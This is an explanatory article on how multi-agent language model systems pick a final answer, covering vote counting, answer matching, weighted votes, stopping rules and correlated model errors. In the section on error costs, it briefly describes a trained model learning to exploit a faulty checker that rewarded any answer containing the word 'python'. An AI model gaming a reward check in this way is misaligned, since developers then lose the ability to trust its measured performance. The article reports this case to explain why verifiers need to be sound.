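# How multi-agent language model systems decide which answers are correct

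## What the system must decide, and on what evidence

A language model is a computer program that writes text in reply to a prompt. A multi-agent system runs several instances of one or more language models on the same task. Each instance is an agent, with its own prompt, role or tools. Agents that share a model can still disagree, because the model chooses each word partly at random. The system can therefore produce several different answers, but the person who asked usually wants one.

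Such systems are already in use. Microsoft's Researcher, which writes research reports, has a mode named Model Council that gives the same question to agents built on OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude. According to Microsoft's *Use model choice in the Researcher agent*, the user gets both full reports and a summary of where they agree and differ, and then chooses between them. Anthropic's Code Review decides more on its own. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, a team of agents searches a proposed code change for bugs in parallel, checks the findings to filter out false alarms, and ranks the rest. A deeper version, documented in Anthropic's *Find bugs with ultrareview*, reports a finding to the programmer only after independently reproducing it.

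Tillmann (2025), in *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving*, found three main ways to get from many answers to one: a majority vote, a judge (usually another model that reads the answers and picks one), and consensus, which Tillmann takes to mean that no agent objects to the proposed answer. Papers do not always distinguish voting from consensus. All three methods rely on the models' own output, but a system can also test an answer with an outside tool or ask a person.

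### Producing a right answer and selecting it

Take a small question. Someone tosses two fair coins, and the first lands heads. What is the chance that both land heads? The right answer is one half, since only the second coin is still open. Suppose five agents reply like this:

| Agent | Answer as written | Right? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | No: ignores what the first coin did |
| 2 | 1/2 | Yes |
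| 3 | 0.5 | Yes |
| 4 | 1/3 | No: fits "at least one coin landed heads" |
| 5 | 1/2. | Yes, with a full stop at the end |

A candidate answer is one that at least one agent has proposed, so the candidates here are a quarter, a half and a third. One of them is right, but the system still has to select it without an answer key.

These two steps fail separately. Ma, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct but Unselectable*, describe a multiple-choice question whose correct answer was J. Of eight replies, three contained no readable answer, three gave A, one gave J and one gave F. The vote returned A, although the pool of replies included J. For any rule that picks from a pool, final accuracy is the share of questions with a correct answer in the pool, multiplied by the share of those questions on which the rule picks it.

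In *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity*, Hu (2026) measured both factors on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, with five programs per problem from one model. The first program was correct 72.33% of the time, and at least one of the five was correct 84.07% of the time. When a model of the same family chose among the five, accuracy rose to 75.83%. Choosing by the tests that come with the problems instead raised it to 80.47%, so this method chose a correct program in about 96% of the pools that had one.

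The 84.07% is the score of a perfect selector, a hypothetical rule that is right whenever any agent is right. Papers often call this selector an oracle. Its score is the upper limit for every rule that picks among candidates. Nobody can deploy it because it needs the answer key, and *FinExam-10K* (2026), a study of financial questions, computes its score only after every answer is final. A system in which agents rewrite their answers can exceed the limit, since a rewrite can add a right answer that the pool lacked. On multiple-choice questions, the limit is also inflated by chance, because a pool that happens to contain every letter contains the right one.

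If each of N agents is right with probability p, independently of the others, the limit is 1 − (1 − p)^N, the probability that at least one is right. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, tested teams from 13 small open models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. A single agent got 34.3% right on average. For 30 agents, the formula gives a limit above 99.99%, but the measured limit was 54.4%.

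The formula goes wrong because p varies from question to question. A model is nearly always right on some problems and nearly always wrong on others, where even thirty attempts add very little. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) shows that as more agents are added, the limit on accuracy approaches the share of questions the model has any chance of answering correctly. Voting achieved almost none of even this modest possible gain. Going from two agents to thirty raised the vote's accuracy on GSM8K by 0.3 points, and across five benchmarks the thirty-agent vote stayed 4.8 to 20.1 points below the perfect selector. Fortuna and Bertalanič asked for the answer before the reasoning, which lowers accuracy. The two models that reasoned first anyway gained more from voting (7.2 and 2.8 points), so the size of the gap probably does not apply to current systems.

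### Three kinds of evidence

Agreement among models is the easiest evidence to get, and it is available for any question. But it shows only which answer these models tend to give. Fortuna and Bertalanič prove that when agents share one model, adding votes only makes the group more likely to choose that model's most common answer, even if that answer is wrong. Agents built on different models can share mistakes too. The section on shared mistakes below describes a legal test that examined this with fifteen models.

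A checker is a tool outside the models that tests an answer, such as a proof assistant, a solver, a test suite or a database lookup. Its verdict does not depend on how many agents support the answer, so a correct answer can be accepted even if only one agent gives it. But many questions have no checker, and a checker tests only one property. In a survey of 58 studies, *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out that Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, certifies only that a proof establishes the formal statement, not that the statement captures the intended problem. Similarly, a test suite passes a faulty program if none of its tests trigger the fault.

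People can judge what the other two leave out, including whether the question was the right one to ask, but they don't always agree. In *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale* (Ahmed and Elafifi, 2026), two researchers blindly scored 100 open-ended answers, and their rankings correlated at 0.73, where 1 would mean the same order. Human attention is also scarce. Before Anthropic introduced Code Review, only 16% of proposed changes at the company received substantive comments.

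### Matching answers before counting them

A program that counts votes must first decide which answers are the same. It extracts the final answer from each reply, tidies it, and compares it with the others. For example, Ahmed and Elafifi's program takes the contents of the last answer box in a mathematical reply, or the last number if there is no box.

The crudest comparison is exact match, character by character. On the coin question, all five answers are different strings, so each gets one vote. If the tie rule favours the earliest answer, the system returns 1/4, which is wrong. A program that tests for symbolic equivalence reads each answer as a mathematical expression and checks whether the expressions are equal. Among the same five answers, 1/2, 0.5 and "1/2." now count as the same answer, which wins with three votes.

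Hu compared grouping answers by equivalence with voting on their written forms, using 250 hard competition problems with three runs each. Grouping was 4.67 percentage points more accurate. It corrected 39 of the vote's wrong results and made 4 of its correct results wrong.

Matching programs can fail to recognize equivalent answers. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrote 4,990 known answers in ways that preserve their meaning and used four matchers to compare the rewrites with reference answers. The matchers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. Two configurations of one library disagreed on 49.9% of the pairs, and both rejected "1/2." as a match for "1/2". Whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures under the library's default setting. These percentages are not error rates in ordinary use, because agents produce some variants more often than others. A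 vote compares candidate answers with one another instead of with a reference answer, but a matcher that cannot equate "1/2." with "1/2" will also split votes for the same answer.

In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) took 226,000 real replies to mathematics problems, all marked wrong by a rule-based matcher, and had two language models regrade them. Both models agreed that 38.5% were right, and a manual check of 200 of those confirmed all but one. The most common cause of these errors was ordinary language in the answer, followed by differences in formatting and in notation, such as an interval in place of an inequality.

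Matchers can also treat different answers as the same. One of Xin's four programs tolerates a relative difference of one part in ten thousand, so it accepts 10,001 for 10,000 and any off-by-one answer when the correct number is larger. Under the instructions that *CoSineVerifier* (2025) gives a model for comparing answers, 2.909 counts as 32/11 and 16 counts as 16 km. Accepting the bare 16 is harmless if the question specifies the unit, but otherwise it may mean 16 miles. A model used as a matcher can also make odd mistakes. In *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026), a model graded 114 constructed mathematics cases, and its only mistake was accepting an empty answer.

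Free text has no expression to compare, so the system groups replies by meaning. If the question asks for the capital of France, a chatty reply that names Paris and a plain one that does the same should land in one group, to borrow an example from *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* (2025). *HEDGE* (2025) compares two techniques:

- Mutual entailment: a model tests whether each reply implies the other, and the program groups those that do.
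- Embedding similarity: a second model turns each reply into a list of numbers, so that replies with similar meanings get similar lists, and the program groups replies whose similarity exceeds a threshold.

*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) notes that similarity between answers is only a proxy for whether they mean the same thing. "Take it with food" and "do not take it with food" share nearly every word but mean the opposite.

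Ahmed and Elafifi built a voting rule that uses embeddings. Their program groups the replies, finds the largest group, and returns the reply closest on average to the rest of that group. On 200 mathematics problems, where the program compares only the extracted answers, this added 8.5 points of accuracy with a small model. On open-ended text, it added at most 0.30 points on a ten-point scale across three small models. Almost all the open-ended replies to a prompt fell into one group, so there was no real choice between groups.

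Sometimes there is no single correct way to group answers. *Calibrated?* (2026), a study of medical questions, acknowledges this, and its instructions to the grouping model show why. One instruction is to group answers that recommend the same drug or drug class, and another is to separate answers that recommend different drugs. Ibuprofen and naproxen are different drugs of the same class, so both instructions apply. Whoever designs the vote has to decide whether they count as one candidate or two, and the decision can change the winner.

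### Four outcomes and their measures

Once the system has a leading candidate, it can accept the answer and act on it, reject it, leave the case undecided, or escalate it to a human reviewer. A case is undecided when the evidence supports neither accepting nor rejecting the answer, for instance because a checker crashed or ran out of time. A separate section covers what to do next in that case.

Undecided cases should be counted separately from rejections. Xin shows that otherwise a matcher that crashes on every input would get credit for never accepting a wrong answer. One of the four matchers returned a verdict on only 87.3% of the rewrites, but all of those verdicts were right. Its problem was in reading answers, which a single error rate would have hidden.

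Here are invented counts for 1,000 questions, with one leading candidate each:

| Outcome | Candidate right | Candidate wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 630 | 20 | 650 |
| Reject | 30 | 120 | 150 |
| Undecided | 40 | 50 | 90 |
| Escalate | 50 | 60 | 110 |
| Total | 750 | 250 | 1,000 |

The leading candidates are right in 750 of 1,000 cases, so their accuracy is 75%. The system accepted 20 of the 250 wrong answers, so its false acceptance rate is 8%. It rejected 30 of the 750 right answers, so its false rejection rate is 4%, or 9.3% if undecided cases count as rejections. It decided 800 cases without a person, which is a coverage of 80%, and made errors in 50 of those, or 6.25%.

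Someone who acts on accepted answers will care most about the error rate among them, which is 20 of 650, or 3.1%. That rate depends on the questions as well as the system. Suppose the questions were harder, so that only 250 of the 1,000 candidates were right, but the system's acceptance rates for right and wrong answers did not change. It would then accept 210 right answers and 60 wrong ones, and the error rate among accepted answers would rise to 22%. A low error rate on an easy test set is therefore weak evidence of a low error rate on harder questions.

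*Theoria* (2026) reports results for a system that either certifies an answer or declines to, on difficult exam questions. It certified 105 answers, 56.8% of those it processed, and strict grading found 91.4% of them right. Of the declined answers, 42.5% were wrong, about five times the rate among certified ones, but most were right. The 91.4% figure depends partly on how closely answers had to match the answer key. When graders also credited defensible answers that departed from the key in convention or interpretation, all 105 passed.

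### What each error costs

Suppose a is the loss from accepting a wrong answer, r is the loss from rejecting a correct one, and q is the probability that the answer is correct. The expected loss is (1 − q)a from accepting and qr from rejecting, so accepting has the lower expected loss when q exceeds a/(a + r). This threshold is one half when the two losses are equal, and 95% when the loss from a false acceptance is 19 times as large.

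In Code Review, each candidate is a claim that the program has a bug. Accepting a false claim wastes an engineer's time, while rejecting a true one may let the bug through. Anthropic describes a one-line change that looked routine but would have broken authentication for a live service. The system should therefore report fairly freely, though engineers will stop reading the reports if too many are false. Engineers mark fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect, but this figure does not cover bugs the agents missed. Wrongly approving a change puts faulty code into service, and Anthropic leaves approval to a person.

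When developers instead use a checker to train a model, rewarding the answers it accepts, false acceptances can do more harm than false rejections. Random false rejections mostly slow learning, but a false acceptance that the model can learn to trigger may ruin it. In an experiment by Egashira and colleagues, surveyed by Gupta and Joshi, the checker wrongly rewarded answers containing the word "python". The model's accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a sound checker.

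## Counting votes: majority, weighted votes and when to stop asking

Once the program has matched the answers, it can count them. An answer has a majority if it gets more than half of the votes, and a plurality if it gets more votes than any other answer. Papers about language models often call both "majority voting", although many of the systems they describe require only a plurality.

### The jury theorem

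The best-known argument for counting votes comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician who wrote in 1785 about groups that choose between two options, as a jury does. Suppose that n people vote, that n is odd, and that each voter is right with the same probability p, independently of the others. The majority is right if at least (n + 1)/2 voters are right, which happens with probability

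P = Σ C(n, m) · p^m · (1 − p)^(n − m), with m running from (n + 1)/2 to n.

m is the number of correct votes, and C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m voters out of n. As n grows, P rises towards 1 if p is above one half and falls towards 0 if p is below one half.

For nine voters who are each right 70% of the time, the probabilities of getting five, six, seven, eight and nine right votes are 0.1715, 0.2668, 0.2668, 0.1556 and 0.0404, which add up to 0.901. The group is wrong about 10% of the time, compared with 30% for one voter. For nine voters who are each right 45% of the time, the sum is 0.379, so the group does worse than any of its members.

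Adding two voters to an odd-sized group can change the result only if the group was split by a single vote and both new voters side with the losing answer. If each voter is right with probability p, the chance that they turn a wrong result into a right one, divided by the chance that they turn a right result into a wrong one, is p/(1 − p). This ratio is above 1 exactly when p is above one half, so adding voters makes the group more accurate in that case and less accurate when p is below one half.

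According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, Condorcet's two assumptions are hard to satisfy at once. Voters who never communicate can still make the same mistakes, for instance because they saw the same misleading evidence. And people who are usually right can still be wrong most of the time on some kinds of question. The next section covers how to measure shared mistakes.

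A model's average accuracy can hide questions on which voting makes it less accurate. Suppose a model is right with probability 0.95 on half of the questions and 0.45 on the other half, which averages 0.70. Taking the majority of nine votes raises its accuracy to almost 1 on the easy half but lowers it to 0.379 on the hard half. The new average is 0.689, slightly worse than a single vote.

### Why a plurality can be right when most voters are wrong

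With more than two possible answers, voters who are usually wrong can still be accurate as a group. Suppose the same nine voters, each with an accuracy of 0.45, are asked for a number, and wrong answers vary so widely that no two voters make the same mistake. The right answer then needs only two votes to win. At least two of the nine voters are right with probability 1 − 0.55^9 − 9 × 0.45 × 0.55^8, or 0.961, so the group is far more accurate than when all wrong votes went to the same answer, where its accuracy was 0.379.

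List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic Democracy*, proved a general version. If each voter is more likely to choose the right answer than any particular wrong one, and the votes are independent, the right answer is the most likely plurality winner, and its chance of winning approaches 1 as the group grows. They give an example with five options, where each voter picks the right one with probability 0.35 and the wrong ones with probabilities 0.20, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.15. The right answer wins outright with probability 0.506 among 11 voters and 0.974 among 101. The probability rises much more slowly when one wrong answer is nearly as popular as the right one. With three options at 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, the right answer wins with probability 0.692 among 101 voters and 0.965 among 1,001.

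How many votes a system needs therefore depends on the lead, Δ, which is the probability of the right answer minus that of the most likely wrong one. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, proved a bound for N independent agents with the same tendencies and K possible answers. If N is greater than K/Δ², the right answer wins with probability at least

1 − exp(−N(Δ/√K − 1/√N)²).

With four options and a lead of 0.2, the bound applies only above 100 votes, and it takes 746 votes to guarantee a 95% chance that the correct answer wins. That is far too cautious for choosing the size of a real panel. List and Goodin calculated a case with the same lead and number of options (0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1) and found that 101 voters give a 98.7% chance. The bound is more useful for showing that halving the lead quadruples the number of votes needed.

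### From repeated samples to several models

In 2022, Wang and colleagues proposed self-consistency. A program asks one model the same question many times, has it reason in writing each time, and returns the most frequent final answer. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (Sakai, Song and Larson, 2026) describes this as standard practice for reasoning tasks.

Choi and colleagues measured how much accuracy improves with five votes instead of one. With Alibaba's small model Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy rose from 81.4% to 99.0% on arithmetic, but only from 78.7% to 79.4% on multiple-choice medical questions. One would expect this difference if wrong sums scatter over many values, while wrong medical answers are limited to a few options. The contrast was weaker with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which gained 15.8 points on arithmetic and 7.6 on the medical questions.

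Systems can also collect votes from different models. *EMS* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with sampling one model repeatedly, on six benchmarks and using older models from six companies. The best single model averaged 83.92%, a vote among ten samples from one model averaged 84.91%, and a vote among nine models, with one answer each, averaged 86.38%. The gap between the two voting methods was largest on MATH500, a set of competition mathematics problems, where the nine models scored 84.80% and the repeated samples 82.00%. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the nine-model vote was no better than the best model alone.

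Any such vote can end in a tie. An odd number of voters prevents ties only when there are two answers. With three answers, nine votes can split 4–4–1. A program can pick one of the tied answers at random, take the one that came first, ask another agent, or leave the case undecided. The choice can affect reported accuracy considerably. Suppose two agents are always right and two others each guess at random between the right answer and the same wrong one. A quarter of their votes end in a tie. The group is right 87.5% of the time if ties are broken at random, but only 75% of the time if ties count as errors.

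### Giving better voters more weight

When some voters are more accurate than others, counting their votes equally ignores useful information. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, simulated four independent voters with accuracies of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 on 10,000 questions with two options. With equal votes, the group was right 85.13% of the time, less often than the best voter alone (90.34%). With the best possible weights, the group was right 91.37% of the time.

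Those weights follow from a short argument. Suppose answers A and B are equally likely before anyone votes. A voter with accuracy p is p/(1 − p) times as likely to choose A when A is right as when B is right. If the voters are independent, these ratios multiply, so their logarithms add. The program should therefore give each vote the weight log(p/(1 − p)) and choose the answer with the larger total. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy*, showed that this rule gives the group its best chance of being right. *Ranking of weighted majority rules* credits the same weights to Nitzan and Paroush (1982).

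In natural logarithms, a voter with an accuracy of 0.9 has a weight of 2.197. A voter with an accuracy of 0.6 has a weight of 0.405, and five of them together have 2.027. If all five disagree with the better voter, the program should still choose its answer, but the odds are only 9 to 7.6, so that answer is right in just 54% of such cases. A sixth opponent with an accuracy of 0.6 would reverse the decision, and so would correcting the better voter's estimated accuracy from 0.9 to 0.88. A voter with an accuracy of 0.5 gets no weight, and one below 0.5 gets a negative weight, because its vote is evidence for the other answer.

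Liu and colleagues found only a small benefit from weighting votes with real models. Weighting the nine models by past performance raised average accuracy from 86.38% to 86.61%. Weighting them by their self-reported confidence lowered it to 85.79%.

### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

To weight votes by accuracy, a designer has to know the accuracies, and measuring them normally requires an answer key. But agreement between agents contains some of the same information. Suppose three agents answer many yes-or-no questions and make independent mistakes, and that each is equally accurate whether the right answer is yes or no. Two agents with accuracies p and q agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is a = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). This rearranges to

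(2p − 1)(2q − 1) = 2a − 1.

If agents 1 and 2 agree on 82% of questions, and agent 3 agrees with each of them on 58%, these rates give three equations for the three agents' accuracies. The only solution in which the agents do better than chance is 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6.

Dawid and Skene published a more general method in 1979, which handles more agents and more than two answers. It starts with provisional answers, such as the plurality winners, and uses them to estimate how often each agent gives each answer when a particular answer is correct. From these estimates it calculates new probabilities for the answers to every question, then re-estimates the agents' reliability, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change. This is an example of expectation-maximization. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* warns that the method assumes the agents' errors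 are independent given the correct answer, which is a poor assumption for language models with similar training data.

Ai and colleagues propose two rules for multiple-choice questions. Optimal Weight extends the logarithmic weights to K options:

1. Shuffle the options of each question, so that no letter is right more often than another.
2. Give an agent with accuracy x the weight log((K − 1)x/(1 − x)).
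3. Add up the weights behind each option and choose the largest total.

With four options, an agent with an accuracy of 0.4 gets a positive weight, because guessing would be right only a quarter of the time. If all agents are equally accurate, they get equal weights. A plain vote is therefore the best rule for repeated samples from one model, as long as the samples are independent and only the final answers are available.

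Without an answer key, Optimal Weight needs estimated accuracies. One version looks for the accuracies that best reproduce the agreement between agents, much as in the three-agent example. Another treats the output of the second rule, Inverse Surprising Popularity, as the truth and scores the agents against it. Inverse Surprising Popularity works as follows:

1. Over many questions, count how often each agent gives a particular answer when another agent gives a particular answer.
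2. On a new question, take each agent in turn and use these counts to estimate its chance of giving answer s if the other agents had given answers they did not give. Average over those agents and answers.
3. Add up the chances to get an expected number of votes for s, and subtract it from the number s received. Choose the answer with the largest difference.

Suppose the two agents who are always right vote for A and the two who toss a coin vote for B. The reliable agents always agree, so if one had voted for B, the other's chance of voting for A would be zero. A coin tosser's vote for B leaves that chance at one half. Averaged over the other three agents, a reliable agent's chance of voting for A is therefore (0 + ½ + ½)/3, or one third, while each coin tosser's is one half. The expected number of votes is 5/3 for A and 7/3 for B. Each received two, so A wins because it got more votes than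 expected and B got fewer.

However, the calculation depends only on agreement, so two copies of a bad model that always give the same answer, and are right half the time, would produce the same counts and win the same tie.

Ai and colleagues tested both rules with four models: GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-14B, Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4. UltraFeedback asks which of two replies is better. ARMMAN, named after a non-profit organization, asks which pregnant women and new mothers are likely to drop out of a telephone health programme. The percentages of right answers were:

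| Test | Equal votes | Inverse Surprising Popularity | Optimal Weight, estimated accuracies | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 72.21 | 73.26 | 73.66 | 73.14 |
| MMLU | 89.32 | 90.01 | 90.37 | 91.02 |
| ARMMAN | 85.24 | 85.78 | 85.78 | 85.32 |

The gains over equal votes are between 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points. On the MMLU questions where at least two models had chosen the same wrong option, Optimal Weight gained more, raising accuracy from 17.23% to 24.79%, while Inverse Surprising Popularity reached only 18.66%. On MMLU as a whole, the best single model beat every form of voting, so a designer who can label some questions should check whether one model is enough.

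### Letting uncertain voters delegate

A vote among samples from one model can do better than equal counting if it also takes into account the reasoning behind each answer. Sakai and colleagues drew 128 replies per question from a very small model, Qwen3-1.7B, and divided them into 16 groups of eight. Each group votes for its most common answer and keeps its whole vote if all eight replies agree. Otherwise, the program moves part of the vote to groups with similar written reasoning, and may move some of it on again from there, until every share of a vote has settled on an answer.

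On 12,032 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, delegation was right 42.2% of the time and a plain vote 40.7%. A perfect selector among the 16 groups would have reached 44.7%. On the 8,099 questions without a lopsided vote, delegation corrected 366 of the plain vote's errors and introduced 185 new ones. Sakai and colleagues counted every tie in the plain vote as wrong, so some of the gain comes from breaking ties, and breaking them at random would also have produced some right answers.

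They also worked out when delegation overturns the leading answer. Suppose k of n groups support the leader and m support its rival. Let α be the share of its vote that a group keeps, and λ the share of the rest that goes to the other side. In a simplified model where all groups on one side behave alike, the rival wins exactly when

n(r₁λ₁ − r₂λ₂) > k − m,

where r = (1 − α)/α, and the subscripts 1 and 2 stand for the leader's side and the rival's. In other words, the leader's supporters have to be unsure and pass many votes across, while the rival's supporters pass fewer back. On one philosophy question, ten groups chose a wrong answer and six the right one. The left side of the formula was about 5.4 and the margin was 4, so the right answer won. The formula predicted the winner on 96.5% of the questions without a lopsided vote where one of the two leading answers won.

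Delegation fails when the model is more consistent in its mistakes than in its right answers. On one engineering question, seven groups chose the right answer and seven chose the same wrong one. The wrong answer won because the replies within its groups agreed more. Asking the model to rate how likely its answers were to be right would not have solved the problem, because in this experiment its ratings separated right answers from wrong ones slightly worse than chance.

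### When to stop asking

A vote with a fixed number of agents often continues after the result is certain. With nine agents, an answer that has five votes cannot lose. Liu and colleagues built a system that first asks five agents, then adds one at a time until some answer has five votes or all nine agents have replied. It was as accurate as the full vote (86.38%) but needed only 6.52 agents on average when it asked them in random order. Asking the most reliable agents first reduced this to 6.10, so most of the saving came from stopping early. The system measures reliability by how often an agent agreed with the group in the past, which requires no answer key but also rates agents as more reliable when they share the group's mistakes.

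Asking only five random agents and counting their votes used even less computation but lowered accuracy to 84.37%. The system could also stop a little sooner without changing any result. If seven agents have split 4–1–1–1, the last two cannot change the winner, even though no answer has five votes yet. The disadvantage of any such rule is that asking agents one after another takes longer than asking them all at once.

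Another rule has no fixed number of voters. The program keeps asking until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. With two possible answers and independent votes that are right with probability p, the accuracy of this rule has a simple formula. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead. For k = 3, one example is right, wrong, right, right, right. If the sequence contains w wrong votes, its probability is p^(w + k) · (1 − p)^w. Now reverse every vote. This gives a sequence that ends with the wrong answer k ahead, and its probability is p^w · (1 − p)^(w + k). The original sequence is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as its reverse, whatever w is. The same ratio holds for every such pair, so the right answer wins with probability

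p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k).

With p = 0.7 and k = 3, this is 0.343/(0.343 + 0.027), or 0.927. The average number of votes is k(2P − 1)/(2p − 1), where P is the probability just calculated, and here it comes to 6.4. Under the same assumptions, the rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Accuracy | Average number of votes |
|---|---|---|
| Nine votes | 0.901 | 9.0 |
| Nine votes at most, stop when one answer has five | 0.901 | 6.9 |
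| Lead of two | 0.845 | 3.4 |
| Lead of three | 0.927 | 6.4 |
| Lead of four | 0.967 | 9.3 |

Stopping when one answer leads by three votes takes fewer votes on average, and is more accurate, than stopping when one answer has five votes out of nine, because it collects more votes when the count is close. It stops at 3–0 but continues at 5–4, which is weak evidence. At 5–4 the right and wrong votes cancel except for one, so the winner is right with probability 0.7, the same as after a single vote.

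If the wrong answer is the more likely one, requiring a larger lead makes it more likely to win. With p = 0.45, a required lead of three gives an accuracy of 0.354. If several answers are about equally likely, the vote may take very long, so a practical system needs a maximum number of votes and has to treat cases that reach it as undecided.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applies this rule to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. A model that makes one mistake per thousand moves has practically no chance of finishing without an error. Meyerson and colleagues therefore gave each move to a separate set of agents, all running on the small model GPT-4.1 mini.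 Each agent saw the general strategy, the position of the disks and the previous move, and replied with the next move and the resulting position. The system accepted a reply once it was three votes ahead, and it completed the puzzle without error.

The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, which is why a lead of three was enough. By the formula, a 95% chance of a perfect run of this length requires a lead of three if one vote in a thousand is wrong, and a lead of eight if one in ten is wrong. Even if only 70% of votes are right, a lead of 20 would be enough, and reaching it would take about 50 votes per move.

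The puzzle suits this method unusually well because the prompt included the strategy, each move has one correct answer, and the steps were small enough for the model to get nearly all of them right. Meyerson and colleagues leave open how many important tasks people can divide this way.

Even here, the votes were not fully independent. Most moves needed only three votes, but one took 18 rounds. If errors were independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on at most one or two moves in the whole puzzle. Both were wrong much more often when the program accepted very long replies and tried to repair badly formatted ones. Discarding those replies prevented some of these cases.

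## Measuring whether the voters make the same mistakes

The accuracy formulas in the previous section, from the jury theorem to the rule that waits for a lead of three votes, assume that agents make errors independently. In practice, several agents get the same question wrong more often than they would if their errors were independent. How often this happens depends on the models and the task, so a designer has to measure it, usually on a sample of questions with known answers.

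### Why models fail on the same questions

One reason voters make the same mistakes is that some questions are harder than others, which also makes the simple formula for the perfect selector too optimistic. According to Fortuna and Bertalanič, this difference in difficulty is the only reason when the voters are repeated samples from one model.

*RAL2M* (2026), a study of automated service systems, points to another reason different models fail together, which is the large overlap in the internet text that companies use to train them. Some models also share components. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that a Llama model for images and text gave the same wrong answer as a related text-only Llama in 97% of the cases where both were wrong. For a Google model and one from the company Writer, the figure was 99.87%, although nobody has publicly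 reported a connection between the two.

Kim and colleagues compared the published answers of 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard and 71 models on Stanford's Helm leaderboard. All the questions were multiple choice. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 60% on Helm. If they had chosen randomly among the wrong options, they would have agreed 13% and 33% of the time. These baselines are a little too low, because some wrong options are more tempting than others to any reader.

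Two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often than models from different companies, by 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2.2 on Helm. Accuracy mattered more on Helm, where two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on wrong answers about 13.5 points more often than two average models. This may be because the questions strong models still miss tend to have an especially tempting wrong option or a mistake in the answer key.

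Models can make the same mistake because a question is faulty. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, on 305 four-option questions. The models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. All 15 missed the same five questions. One of these required a document that the prompt did not include, one was ambiguous, and one depended on a contested legal doctrine. In the other two, the right answer was "both" or "none", and models tend to prefer a concrete option. Real users also forget to attach documents, so a designer shouldn't dismiss such failures as artefacts of the test.

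### How often two models accept the same false claim

Suppose one model checks another's work, and the system trusts a claim if both accept it. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use the term false agreement for cases where both accept the same false claim. If the models accept false claims with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and r is the correlation between their errors, the rate of false agreement is

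p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

The correlation is 0 if the models' errors are independent, and 1 if the models have equal error rates and always fail together. By the formula, two models with error rates of 10% and a correlation of 0.3 both fail 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.09 = 3.7% of the time, compared with 1% if their errors were independent. Each model therefore exposes only about six of every ten errors by the other, instead of nine.

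Measuring p₁, p₂ and r requires labelled claims, but Gorbett and colleagues also describe a check that works without labels. The program prepares pairs of claims in which exactly one is true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72", and asks each model about each claim separately. A model that accepts both claims has made a mistake, whichever one is true. If both models accept both claims, they have accepted the same false one. The share of pairs where this happens is therefore a lower bound on the rate of false agreement.

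The check misses every shared error in which the models don't contradict themselves. If both models wrongly accept that 61 is larger and reject that it is smaller, their answers follow the same pattern as those of two correct models. Suppose two models accept the same false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and also accept the true claim in 6 of them. The check finds those 6 and misses the other 4. Gorbett and colleagues prove that unlabelled answers cannot give a higher lower bound on shared errors without further assumptions. A low result is also weak evidence of safety, because models that rarely contradict themselves score near zero however many errors they share.

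The tests covered 15 models with downloadable weights, from 1.7 to 405 billion parameters, in the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Qwen and GPT-J families. On three datasets, after a correction for the models' tendency to say yes, 8% to 37% of what both models in a typical pair accepted was false. The check alone established that at least 2% to 11% was false. On a set of simple factual statements, less than 3% was false. The models had to answer without reasoning first, so current systems may do considerably better.

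### The effective number of votes

For a larger panel, the usual summary is the effective number of votes, which is how many independent votes would carry as much information as the correlated ones. With k voters and an average correlation r between their errors, it is

k/(1 + (k − 1)r).

The formula comes from comparing variances. If each voter is wrong with probability p, the share of wrong votes has a variance of p(1 − p)/k when the errors are independent, and 1 + (k − 1)r times that when they are correlated. The effective number is the size of an independent panel with the same variance as the correlated one. Adding voters can never raise it above 1/r.

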